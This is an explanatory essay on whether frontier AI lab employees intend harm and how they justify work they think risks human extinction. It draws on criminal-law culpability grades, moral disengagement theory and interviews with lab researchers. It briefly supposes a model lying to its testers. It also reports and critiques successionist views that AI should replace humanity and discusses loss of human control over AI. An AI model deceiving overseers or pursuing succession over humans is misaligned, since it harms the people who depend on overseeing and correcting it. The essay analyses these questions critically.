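# Do employees of frontier AI companies intend harm, and how do they justify work they consider dangerous?

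## The claim, and what "intending harm" means

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many people who work there, including some of the chief executives, say publicly that the technology could escape human control and kill everyone, yet they continue to build it. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, including when nobody is checking. Continuing to build the technology does not by itself show that these people are lying about the danger or indifferent to it.

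Another explanation doesn't require anyone to lie or intend harm. A project can end in disaster even if everyone working on it would be horrified by the result. Each person tunes a training run, closes a sale or signs a review. They earn a good salary, like their colleagues, and assume somebody else would do the job if they left. If catastrophes happen this way, the decency of the staff does very little to protect everyone else.

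People on both sides of the argument over AI hold this view. An Anthropic employee who does capabilities work (making models more able, as opposed to safer) defended lab staff in a forum discussion about whether to call them evil. The employee wrote that the world would be "a lot safer" if only evil people could end it. In the employee's view, most staff range from deeply principled people to people of ordinary character who tell themselves "a vague story about how they're doing good things". Harsh critics of the labs have similarly written that the people in charge are confused, and that each believes their own work makes a good outcome more likely.

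*Tobacco or Healthy Children* made a similar argument earlier about the cigarette trade, in a section headed "An Unethical Industry Can be Run by Decent People with a Blind Spot". The article suggests that the prevailing story inside a tobacco company is of a thriving business that treats its workers well. The comparison only partly fits the AI labs, because a researcher who can give a percentage chance of human extinction is not blind to that particular risk.

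The claim also has an exception, hence "almost nobody". David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that people in the industry carry on because they think somebody else would do it anyway and because they want to make a great deal of money (testimony on openparliament.ca). He added that some want AI to replace humanity and regard this as "the natural next step in evolution". He pointed to many public comments to that effect but did not estimate how many people hold this view. If they mean it, the end of humanity would be one of their goals.

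### Who works at a lab, and what could go wrong

"Lab employee" covers very different jobs. Pretraining researchers run the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Other researchers then shape its behaviour with further training. Infrastructure engineers keep the chips running, and safety researchers test the model for dangerous abilities. Labs also employ lawyers, recruiters, policy staff and people who sell the product to banks and insurers. A pretraining researcher who finds a more efficient method may directly speed up the development of a dangerous system. A salesperson, who may never have read about extinction risk, contributes only by bringing in revenue that pays for the next model.

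The builders' motives also vary. In *The Singularity Paradox*, the newsletter writer Alberto divides them into two groups. Some would rather do any other work but believe that AI will kill us without them. Others want only this work because they believe that AI will save us thanks to them. He leaves out a large group, found at every company that has grown fast, who see the work as just a job.

The "dangerous outcome" that employees might be contributing to has at least three meanings in this debate. The most publicized is extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. The second is misuse. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fears AI itself less than people who use it "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". The third is more ordinary harm, such as fraud, security breaches, lost privacy and lost jobs. An employee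 who considers extinction a fantasy could still be responsible for the other two. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the idea of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, but still accuses the labs of "reckless experiments" in pursuit of it.

### Four grades of fault

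Newport's adjective has a technical meaning that is more useful than "evil". The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the *Model Penal Code* as a template for US state criminal law. Section 2.02 defines four states of mind. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the aim was to get rid of words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states whose provisions show the Code's influence. Training a model is not in itself a crime, and this report uses the Code's terms to describe states of mind, not to charge anyone.

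From the gravest down, they are:

- *Purpose*: the harm is the person's "conscious object".
- *Knowledge*: the person is aware that the harm is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not they want it.
- *Recklessness*: the person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the harm.
- *Negligence*: the person should have been aware of such a risk and was not.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done in the same situation. Proof of a more serious grade also establishes the less serious ones. If a criminal law does not mention a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness.

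Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the systems her company is building will cause a catastrophe, and she keeps working there. She does not want the catastrophe, so she is not acting with purpose, and 10 per cent is too far from practical certainty to count as knowledge. She has not overlooked the risk either, since she has estimated it. The remaining possibility is recklessness. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is substantial by any standard, so whether she is reckless depends on whether running the risk is justified.

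Whether a risk is defensible depends on more than its size. A surgeon may offer an operation that kills one patient in ten if the disease is otherwise fatal and the patient agrees. A driver who imposes the same risk on pedestrians to get home for dinner has no defence. The engineer, like the surgeon, expects a great benefit, perhaps cures for diseases that now kill millions, but like the driver, she exposes people to a risk they never agreed to.

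Her own share of the risk makes the question even harder. Suppose her work raises the probability of extinction by one in a million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that comes to 8,200 expected deaths. If she is instead more careful than whoever would replace her, and her presence lowers the probability by one in a million, she saves an expected 8,200 lives. The one in a million is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real number. Her defence depends on whether she raises or lowers the risk, and her high pay gives her a financial motive to believe she lowers it.

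A sincere belief that the gamble is worth it does not settle the matter, either. The Code starts from the circumstances known to her, but then compares her conduct with an outside standard. Some people do not even claim that the gamble is worth it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical AI moral judgments swamped by competitive forces* describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50 per cent. Asked how he could go on helping to build it, he answered that in the meantime "I get to have a nice house and car". His answer is honest about his motive but does nothing to justify the risk.

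Because recklessness requires awareness, an engineer who has thought hard about the danger is, oddly, open to a graver charge than a colleague who never considered it. The colleague can be negligent at most. The Code partly closes this gap. Where the law requires knowledge of a fact, it is enough to be aware of a "high probability" that the fact exists, unless the person actually believes otherwise. That would cover someone who strongly suspects that a safety test went badly and deliberately avoids opening the results. The Anthropic employee who objected to the word "evil" conceded that something like negligence or wilful ignorance is "plausibly the primary moral failing of many AI lab employees".

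It also matters whether the fears are sincere. If lab staff talked about extinction only to make the product sound powerful, they would be dishonest, and the engineer's predicament would be fictional. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The early warnings are good evidence that a few founders are sincere. The survey shows that the fear is common outside the companies, but not what any particular employee believes.

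The grade can be higher for more ordinary harms. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be practically certain that some of them will use its product to defraud somebody, much as a carmaker can be certain that some of its cars will kill people. The company therefore can't claim that it never imagined the harm. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm is again a question of justification.

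### How people switch off self-blame

The psychologist Albert Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) is the best-known account of how people do what they would otherwise condemn, and it may help explain why the engineer does not feel reckless. In his theory, people normally keep to their standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't, but this expectation restrains them only when something activates it. Bandura described eight mechanisms by which people keep it inactive without changing their standards. The hospital example below comes from *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement*, and the other examples are invented.

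| Mechanism | How it works | At work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral justification | The harmful act serves a worthy end | "Every month we delay this release, people die of diseases it could help cure." |
| Euphemistic labelling | A mild name hides the act | A team logs a model's lies to its testers as "unexpected outputs". |
| Advantageous comparison | Something worse makes the act look good | "The lab across town hardly tests at all." |
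| Displacement of responsibility | The decision belongs to those above | "Leadership signed off on the launch." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people share the act that nobody owns it | Eleven reviewers approve a release, each relying on the other ten. |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | The person avoids or disputes evidence of harm | A product manager leaves the misuse report unread until after the launch. |
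| Dehumanisation | The people affected stop being people | Hospital staff call patients by their room numbers. |
| Attribution of blame | The victim or the circumstances caused it | "He was warned not to trust the chatbot's advice." |

Bandura thought the first three, combined, were the most powerful because they remove guilt and also make the person begin to feel proud of the work. He also distinguished duty to superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, which employees easily confuse. The most useful functionary feels a strong duty to superiors but no accountability for those effects, so being conscientious at work is not evidence that a person has faced what the work is for.

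Some of Bandura's evidence came from a 1975 experiment in which he and two colleagues put participants in charge of groups solving problems and let them punish poor performance with electric shocks of varying strength. (Nobody actually received a shock.) Participants chose harsher shocks when they shared responsibility for the punishment or when the experimenters had described the group in degrading terms, and much harsher ones when both were true. Participants who decided alone, about people described as human beings, rejected harsh punishment and rarely made excuses. A short laboratory session is quite different, though, from an engineer's decision to keep going to work each day for years.

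Bandura illustrated the slow version with a prison guard who took part in 126 executions by gas. The guard's only task was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair, for which he earned an extra 35 dollars each time. He told an interviewer that he was not the executioner. At first he thought about the executions at home afterwards, but eventually "it was just another job".

Later writers applied the theory to companies. *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) traced the mechanisms in the internal documents and public statements of industries whose products or production methods damage health. *Involving Moral and Ethical Principles in Safety Management Systems*, a study of how companies excuse safety breaches, adds that a firm can hire people "who have a greater propensity to morally disengage", so the workplace need not have changed them. In *AI virtues*, Thilo Hagendorff (2020)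 applied the same mechanisms to people who build AI, and added money and the wish to conform with colleagues as separate pressures. His argument draws on general psychology rather than a study of AI staff.

Critics of Bandura's theory have pointed out that breaking one moral principle for the sake of another is a normal part of moral life; a person who lies to save a life is still following her conscience. The argument "We must build it first because the others are careless" could be moral justification and advantageous comparison in Bandura's sense, but it could also be correct. This is a serious weakness when applying the theory to AI companies, because good reasons can take the same form as the excuses Bandura lists.

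### Many hands

If the worst happened, it could be hard to say who was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described this problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems answerable for it. This is now known as the problem of many hands. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively, and argued for keeping personal responsibility.

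*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) holds that a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. That test clears nearly everyone in a large organisation, because somebody else would have stepped in. Thompson objects that if "someone else would have done it" clears the first engineer, it also clears the replacement, and then the replacement's replacement, until nobody counts as a cause of an outcome that people plainly brought about. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been available to replace it.

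The replaceability argument holds that quitting changes nothing because someone else, perhaps less careful, would take the job. For the reason Thompson gives, this argument doesn't relieve an employee of responsibility for what she did. But it may accurately predict what would happen if she left, which bears on whether staying is wise. An engineer can accept responsibility for her part in the outcome and still argue that her part made things better.

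Thompson holds that ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who didn't foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when everyone has strong reasons to finish fast. People who say "I had no choice" usually had choices but disliked them. Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. Nobody can say which employee caused "the AI catastrophe", but it may well be possible to say who agreed to release the model before the tests were finished.

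Even then, the individual faults added together may look tiny beside the damage. Thompson proposes assigning part of the responsibility to whoever had the knowledge and power to change how the organisation worked but did not, and appointing people in advance to watch for defects in how it works. At a frontier lab, this places more responsibility on those who set launch procedures than on the engineer who follows them, though she still bears her share.

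### Telling a rationalisation from a good reason

A rationalisation is a reason someone gives for conduct that has another cause, such as pay, habit or loyalty. The speaker may believe it completely. Hagendorff draws on research suggesting that people mostly reach moral judgments by intuition and find the arguments afterwards, so sincerity is a poor guide to whether a reason is a rationalisation. How the speaker uses the reason over time is a better guide.

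One test of a justification is whether it changes with the evidence. Suppose our engineer stays because the safety team can block a launch, and then management overrules the team and launches. If she now says she stays because the company needs people like her on the inside, she has kept her conclusion after losing her reason for it, and one may doubt that it was ever her real reason. The columnist Parmy Olson makes this complaint about a whole company in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, where she calls Anthropic's case for building superintelligence "unfalsifiable circular logic". That seems a little too strong. By her own account, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that slowing down AI's improvement of itself would be good, but that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Evidence that those developers would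 slow down too would therefore change the conclusion.

Other people have to fulfil this condition, so one should also ask whether a reason includes a condition for stopping that the speaker could act on alone. "I will resign if we release a model over the objections of our own evaluators" is such a condition, especially if she told a colleague in advance. "I will stop when it becomes too dangerous" is not, because she can keep raising the level of danger she accepts.

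The remaining test is whether the speaker would accept the same reason from a rival. Alberto describes the industry as a chain in which each new company exists to stop an earlier one from winning. The Anthropic employee from the forum discussion believes that capabilities work there reduces the danger on balance, but sees about a 25 per cent chance that this is "a horrible mistake", and thinks the same work at other labs is probably quite bad for the world. Labs do differ, so the employee could be right. But Hagendorff reports that when people rate their own organisation's ethics against others on a scale from 0 to 100, the average is above 50, when it should be 50. If the staff at each of five labs believe that their own lab is the most careful, at least four of the five groups are wrong.

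These tests help show whether an argument is what keeps an engineer at her company, not whether the argument is true. An engineer who stays for her shares may still be right that her replacement would be worse, and one with an admirable rule for when she would stop may be badly wrong about the odds.

And if it is not, explaining what does keep her there does not excuse her conduct. Bandura's mechanisms describe how a person comes to feel blameless, which is different from being blameless. Pressure and honest ignorance can reduce blame, but Thompson still asks whether the person could have done otherwise, and a sought-after engineer usually can. Along with his many examples of atrocities, Bandura described a man who refused to go along with one. During the massacre at My Lai in 1968, an American helicopter pilot who came upon the killing put his aircraft in the line of fire, told his gunner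 to shoot at the approaching American soldiers if they tried to harm the villagers, and radioed for other helicopters to help fly about a dozen villagers out.

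## What lab researchers told an interviewer off the record

Lab employees rarely explain themselves freely in public, because their employers restrict what they may say. Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who worked in the technology industry for four years before reporting on it, interviewed researchers at the frontier labs off the record. Some were friends, and others were acquaintances or strangers. She talked with each for an hour about how AI would change the world and how hopeful they were. She later described their answers to Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded on 4 June 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice.

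Sun asked the researchers how an ordinary American 17-year-old, who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI, should prepare for the future. The researchers included libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics, and they disagreed about AI itself, but almost all said they had no idea what they would tell the 17-year-old. They expected few jobs to be left and thought it was a frightening time to be starting out.

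Sun concluded that the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace workers on a mass scale within a few years. She also said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everybody is "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers. A researcher who believes there is a 10 per cent risk of extinction is reckless at most, but one who is sure that her work will eliminate millions of jobs has something close to knowledge of that harm, which is a higher grade of fault. That researcher may still have a good defence, because putting people out of work is not a crime and useful machines have always done it, but she can't claim that she didn't foresee the harm.

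The researchers may be wrong about jobs. In Truex's *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview from June 2026, Sun argued that they generalise too readily from programming, the only work many of them have ever done. Programming is unusually easy to automate because there is a vast amount of public code to learn from, most of what a programmer needs to know is already in the computer, and anyone can check whether a program runs. Few other jobs have these features. If the researchers are mistaken, the 17-year-old will be better off than they fear, but they kept building while believing they were right.

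### What the interviews can support

Sun has published no transcripts of these conversations and has not said how many there were or how she chose the people. When she speaks of sitting down with "a random researcher", she means somebody she happened to know or meet. She usually gave the researchers' reasons in her own words, as a composite of what several people had told her.

Sun's *notes on AI, labor, and China* mentions more than 50 interviews over two and a half months, a larger number that often comes up in connection with this work. Those interviews were for her New York Times essay of spring 2026, and she spoke to economists, policy experts and policymakers as well as technical researchers, so the number should not be read as a survey of 50 lab employees.

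People who agree to discuss their misgivings with a journalist are probably more troubled than their colleagues, or at least more reflective. Writers also remember striking remarks better than dull ones. Sun does take some care to avoid these biases. According to a profile in the newsletter jdahl, she conducts about 25 interviews before forming a strong opinion, and tells each person at the start that she isn't looking for a quote. After the essay appeared, most of her interviewees thought it accurately described at least one of the main currents in the industry. That is some reassurance that she didn't invent the mood, though it doesn't help much in judging how widespread the mood is.

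In the New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026) writes that industry sources voiced more extreme worries about jobs in private and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". This private pessimism is hard to dismiss as advertising. But people present themselves well even to friends, and an hour's conversation can't establish whether the reason a researcher gives for staying in her job is the real one. The interviews are better evidence of what lab staff believe they are risking, and of which reasons they think sound acceptable, than of what motivates them.

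### Why they said they were building it

Sun said she probably wouldn't build the technology if she believed what many of these researchers believe, so she asked them why they were building it. She thinks their most common answer was hope. The researchers admitted the harms and risks but expected AI, if it went well, to cure all diseases, perhaps even make people immortal, and make houses and cars almost free. Machines would do the jobs, and people would live on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and spend their time with family and friends. Sun believes this vision sincerely inspires many of them.

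The people exposed to the risk, however, may not want what they are supposed to gain. Sun told 80,000 Hours that a universal basic income polls very badly in the United States, that most Americans want to work, and that many people don't want to live forever. But medical advances are among the most popular things AI could bring, so a researcher who takes the gamble for cures has a better claim to be acting on the public's behalf than one who takes it for endless leisure. People who want a cure for cancer may still not accept a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies in the attempt.

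At Anthropic, Sun found people working 80-hour weeks while musing about a world without work. They insisted that a good future was possible, but often seemed unsure whether it was likely or whether they were bringing it about. Anthropic staff have also committed billions of dollars to charities of their choice, many of which try to prevent an AI catastrophe. This makes it unlikely that the donors want a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that their work is justified, because people who felt uneasy about running an unjustified risk might also donate.

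Sun was more disturbed by how many people thought the path of technology was already fixed. On this view, if Anthropic dropped out of the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, so a worried researcher might as well stay and try to make the product safer. Sun reports that the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, have made the bluntest version of this argument in writing: full automation is coming anyway, and people can only speed it up or leave somebody else to start it. Whether or not that is true, people don't usually think of themselves as intending an outcome they believe is inevitable.

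The belief that AI's path is fixed also fits easily with self-interest. If the disruption is coming anyway, a person may as well be on the winning side, and many of the people Sun spoke to cared at least somewhat about securing their own place.

### The "permanent underclass"

The fear behind this is called the "permanent underclass". In the 1960s Americans used "underclass" for the factory workers whom automation had left behind. The current fear is that people have only a short time to build wealth before AI and robots can do all human work. On this view, workers have bargaining power because employers need their labour, and they will lose it once the owners of capital can rent machines that are cheaper and better than people. Everyone will then be stuck in their class for good, with the rich getting richer and the rest living on welfare.

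Sun acknowledges that most economists and AI experts don't expect a permanent underclass, and City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, a reply to her essay, flatly denies that one is coming. Many people who repeat the phrase don't quite believe it either. In *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, Sun calls the talk of escaping the underclass "mostly jokes", but says they express a real anxiety among young tech workers. Chayka took a similar view in the New Yorker.

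Sun takes the joke seriously because she has watched people choose jobs based on it. A friend doing a computer science doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and join AI labs, and had picked dissertation topics to suit. Sun also knows independent writers and policy advocates who have left for the labs. Steven Adler, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, told her that people see few chances to make money in future. He said that some may find it distasteful to earn money from a technology that could kill everyone, but that "many people are just cogs in the machine".

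Not all of this is fear of poverty. At a book club, a young man told Sun that his OpenAI bonus would bring him only an extra $300,000. He was ashamed to have missed the million-dollar tier.

Someone who joins a lab to escape the underclass doesn't want one to exist but helps to create it, much as a shopper who clears the shelves for fear of a shortage helps to cause one. The labs gain another capable researcher, and one fewer person outside them is left to study the effects or argue for a remedy. The fear is a believable explanation of why people take these jobs, but a poor justification, because the job protects only the employee and her family. As Sun pointed out, most people can't escape the underclass "by getting a job at OpenAI".

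### People who would hand the future to AI

All these people would be sorry if disaster befell humanity, but Sun has also met a few who might not be. A man at a conference told her that everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans once AI became as capable as they are. He was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving, and that the future was more worth preserving for them.

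Another man, whom she describes as very influential, talked with her on a walk about what people would do once machines did all the work. He suggested that they might watch personalized entertainment on headsets, with no power over society but perfectly happy. When she asked whether he really wanted that, he said he was much more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than in what happened to humans next year.

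Sun calls such views "successionist-lite". She told 80,000 Hours that she did not think they were common in the labs, and she said only that the people who had voiced them to her were in "the AI community", so they may not work at a lab. David A. Price described the same outlook in the Wall Street Journal and called its adherents "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a passage in which he too calls it "a niche position in the AI world", but one with influential believers. They include Google co-founder Larry Page, who has argued that digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong.

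The best case for the view comes from people who state it openly. Michael Druggan worked at xAI and belonged to what he calls the "worthy successor" movement. PupuWeb quotes him as arguing that if an AI could have "10^100 times the moral significance of a human", stopping it would be "extremely selfish", even if its existence threatened him. The number is only for effect. His argument assumes that a being matters because of what its life is like, whatever its species. A mind whose life was far richer than ours would then matter far more than we do. We condemn a man who lets thousands of strangers die to save himself, and on this view humanity would be doing much the same if it prevented such minds from existing to keep its own place.

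Richard Sutton, a machine learning pioneer who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, draws a similar conclusion from evolution. In a 2015 talk he asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". According to *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, he has since said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". A defender could add that nobody now wishes evolution had stopped at our ancestors.

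This is partly persuasive, since it would be strange if only humans could ever matter morally. But a machine could be extremely intelligent without having any experiences, and then nobody would be there to enjoy the future we had given up. Even if the successor did matter more than we do, that would not entitle it or its builders to kill the people already alive, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with his organs. A lab that lost control of a system also couldn't make sure it was a worthy successor.

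According to TechIssuesToday, Druggan says xAI dismissed him over his posts about the philosophy of AI. In one of them, he replied "Selfish tbh" (to be honest) to a user who would prefer their own child to live. His dismissal suggests that at least one lab did not want to be associated with the view, but his colleagues may simply have learned to keep quiet about it.

Under the Code, whether someone intends harm depends on the result he is aiming at, and it makes no difference that he thinks the result is good. Someone who builds AI so that it will replace humanity is aiming at the end of humanity, however noble he considers it. Someone who wants people comfortable but powerless is aiming at a permanent loss of human control, which most of those people would call a catastrophe even if he doesn't. The man on the walk may not have been aiming at anything. If he is merely indifferent, he is closer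 to being reckless, but in an especially bad way, because new evidence of danger to humans would give him no reason to stop.

Sun named neither man and did not say what their jobs were, so nobody can tell whether these views affect what they build. Qureshi wondered whether such talk was mostly posturing and edgy humour. Sun thought this was a fair question, and answered that people often joke about what they can't otherwise say.

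Even so, counting the people who want AI to take over may understate the danger, because very few people shape the most advanced systems and one person's beliefs can matter a great deal. Sun gave the example of DeepMind, which was running out of money in its early days because venture capitalists wouldn't back a laboratory with no product. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund put in millions of dollars because he personally believed that AI with general, human-like ability was possible. A handful of people who wanted AI to take over could be very dangerous if they ran a lab, even if they would be harmless in junior posts.

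### "Doomer" as an insult

In much of Silicon Valley, worrying about extinction hurts a person's standing more than dismissing it does. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well end in disaster, and Sun has called this "the lowest-status thing a person can be". Opponents say that if the doomers had been around earlier, we would all still be peasants. Sun traces the contempt to three beliefs that the Valley's rival factions share: technology drives all progress, brilliant individuals should be left free to pursue it, and markets work better than anything else. Asking officials to slow AI down conflicts with all three.

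Sun told 80,000 Hours that she had mainly been describing start-ups and their investors. The label carries less stigma in the labs, where many so-called doomers work. Technical safety research is respectable there and comparatively well funded, partly because Geoffrey Hinton and others behind the field's major breakthroughs have themselves warned of the dangers. Most capabilities researchers also care whether their models are aligned, and customers are reluctant to buy models that aren't.

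She worries about the careers young people choose. Start-ups now advertise their disregard for propriety, which she calls "vice signalling"; one, Cluely, has used the slogan "Cheat on everything". She argues that if recklessness looks bolder than caution, some impressionable people who would have gone into safety work will do something else. She offered no figures for this, and the effect would be hard to measure.

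She worries more about people who try to restrain the labs from outside. In journalism and policy work, colleagues may mock or distrust anyone who takes extinction seriously, and the pay is much lower. But she doesn't think lab employees can do either job credibly, because people will rightly see them as mouthpieces for the company. So a young person who fears AI and wants to do something about it will often find both money and respect inside a lab. That may be one reason the labs employ so many people who fear what they are making.

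Those people's fears affect how the companies talk. Sun said that an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care a lot because the best researchers wouldn't join him otherwise. She thought that many of the public statements on safety by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were arguably examples of this. If she is right, that reflects badly on the executives, but it also suggests that the researchers they hope to hire do care about safety, since pretending would otherwise be pointless.

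## Researchers who fear extinction and stay

Sun's researchers spoke off the record, but in September 2026 people still working at frontier labs began saying much the same thing under their own names. They did so after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied publicly that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

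His estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade comes from the same reply, quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* misreported it as under 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. He thought present models posed little risk, but worried about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one.

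Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a thread, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Researchers can nudge a model towards better behaviour, but they have no reliable way to align it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports that he described the industry's tentative plan as building an AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems. The plan is weakest at its first step, because people would have to use the methods Marks calls unreliable to decide whether to trust that AI.

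Marks wrote that companies continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. He does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. He didn't offer the commercial incentives as an excuse, but his hope for his own work would justify doing it if that hope is well founded.

Hubinger and Marks know the danger, so the remaining question is whether they are justified in working for a frontier AI company. Both do safety research, which makes their choice easier to defend than that of a colleague who trains the next model.

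### Twelve interviews on camera

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what drives them, has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic on the site frominside.ai. The Czech technology site SMARTmania summarises them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at DeepMind, says it is at least 10 per cent, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

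Asked why people with such fears stay, Nanda said that he would leave if he didn't believe his work was directly reducing the risk, and that the companies won't stop building these systems just because he goes. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, an Italian article on the series, describes this as understandable but disconcerting. It compares the interviews to a flight on which the captain announces that the chance of arriving is about 50%, then takes off. The passengers would still want to get off, even though a captain who stays in his seat clearly doesn't want the plane to crash.

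Nanda's reason for staying does better than most on the tests for rationalisation, because it includes a condition for leaving that he could act on alone. But the condition depends on his own estimate of how useful his work is. He studies mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and nobody can yet say how much a given finding lowers the chance of extinction. He could therefore overestimate the usefulness of his work for years without seeing any evidence that would make him leave.

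Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers that they should certainly distrust what she says, since the lab pays her. Her advice is sensible, but it applies more to some claims than to others. A paid researcher has an excellent reason to believe that her own job helps, but little reason to exaggerate the chance that her employer will kill everyone, unless fear helps to sell the product. Nanda's account of his usefulness therefore deserves more scepticism than his 10 per cent estimate.

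The twelve interviewees don't represent lab staff in general, and Palisade doesn't claim they do. It approached people through its own contacts, and most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade recorded 22 interviews but had published only twelve when SMARTmania wrote about them. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, no longer works there.

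### How many of their colleagues agree

An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk, has said that most colleagues do not think the way Marks said "AI developers" in general do. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well, but that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" them.

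These accounts are consistent if the fear is strongest in safety teams and among senior staff. Marks took seniority as a sign that the worry is well informed, and senior people do have more information. But many of them joined when the labs were small and few people took superintelligence seriously except those who worried about it. Their concern may come as much from the views they joined with as from what they have learned since.

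An employee can also worry about extinction without expecting it soon. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take public stance*, who works on capabilities at OpenAI, thinks dangerous superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity. But this person thinks the odds of it killing or disempowering us in the next few decades are tiny, and feels good about accelerating the work. The commenter and Irving would both count as worried in a poll of lab staff about extinction, but someone who sincerely thinks the risk is tiny could be negligent at most.

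Silence makes the count harder still. A Bulgarian article, *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, relays a Washington Post report on DeepMind's London staff, many of whom had to sign a promise not to disparage the company in order to get their jobs. Dozens joined a discussion group about the clause. One employee said that even if Google couldn't enforce it, its purpose was to frighten people. Nanda and Phuong spoke anyway, but others may have kept similar fears to themselves. (Hiring and resignations also change who is left to ask.)

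In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed the wider field, asking people who publish on machine learning how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It did not publish the results until September 2026. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 people answered this question, with a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher figures. This appears to be the survey that Scott Alexander cited.

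However, only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted answered the survey. Half of those who answered put the risk at 10 per cent or more, or about 5 per cent of everyone contacted. The true share could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if everyone who didn't answer would put the risk below 10 per cent, to about 95 per cent, if none of them would. Both extremes are unlikely, but we can't tell from the survey alone where the share falls between them.

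The wording of the question also affects the answers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, recalls that the typical answer in AI Impacts' 2022 survey was 5 per cent, rising to 10 per cent when the question mentioned losing control of advanced AI. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction by any route, so people who double their estimate when someone describes that route probably don't have a settled number in mind.

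So we can safely say that many lab researchers fear extinction, including some who lead teams, but not that most employees do. None of the evidence comes from a random sample of a lab's staff, and it hardly covers salespeople and infrastructure engineers.

### Is the fear marketing, or a mistake?

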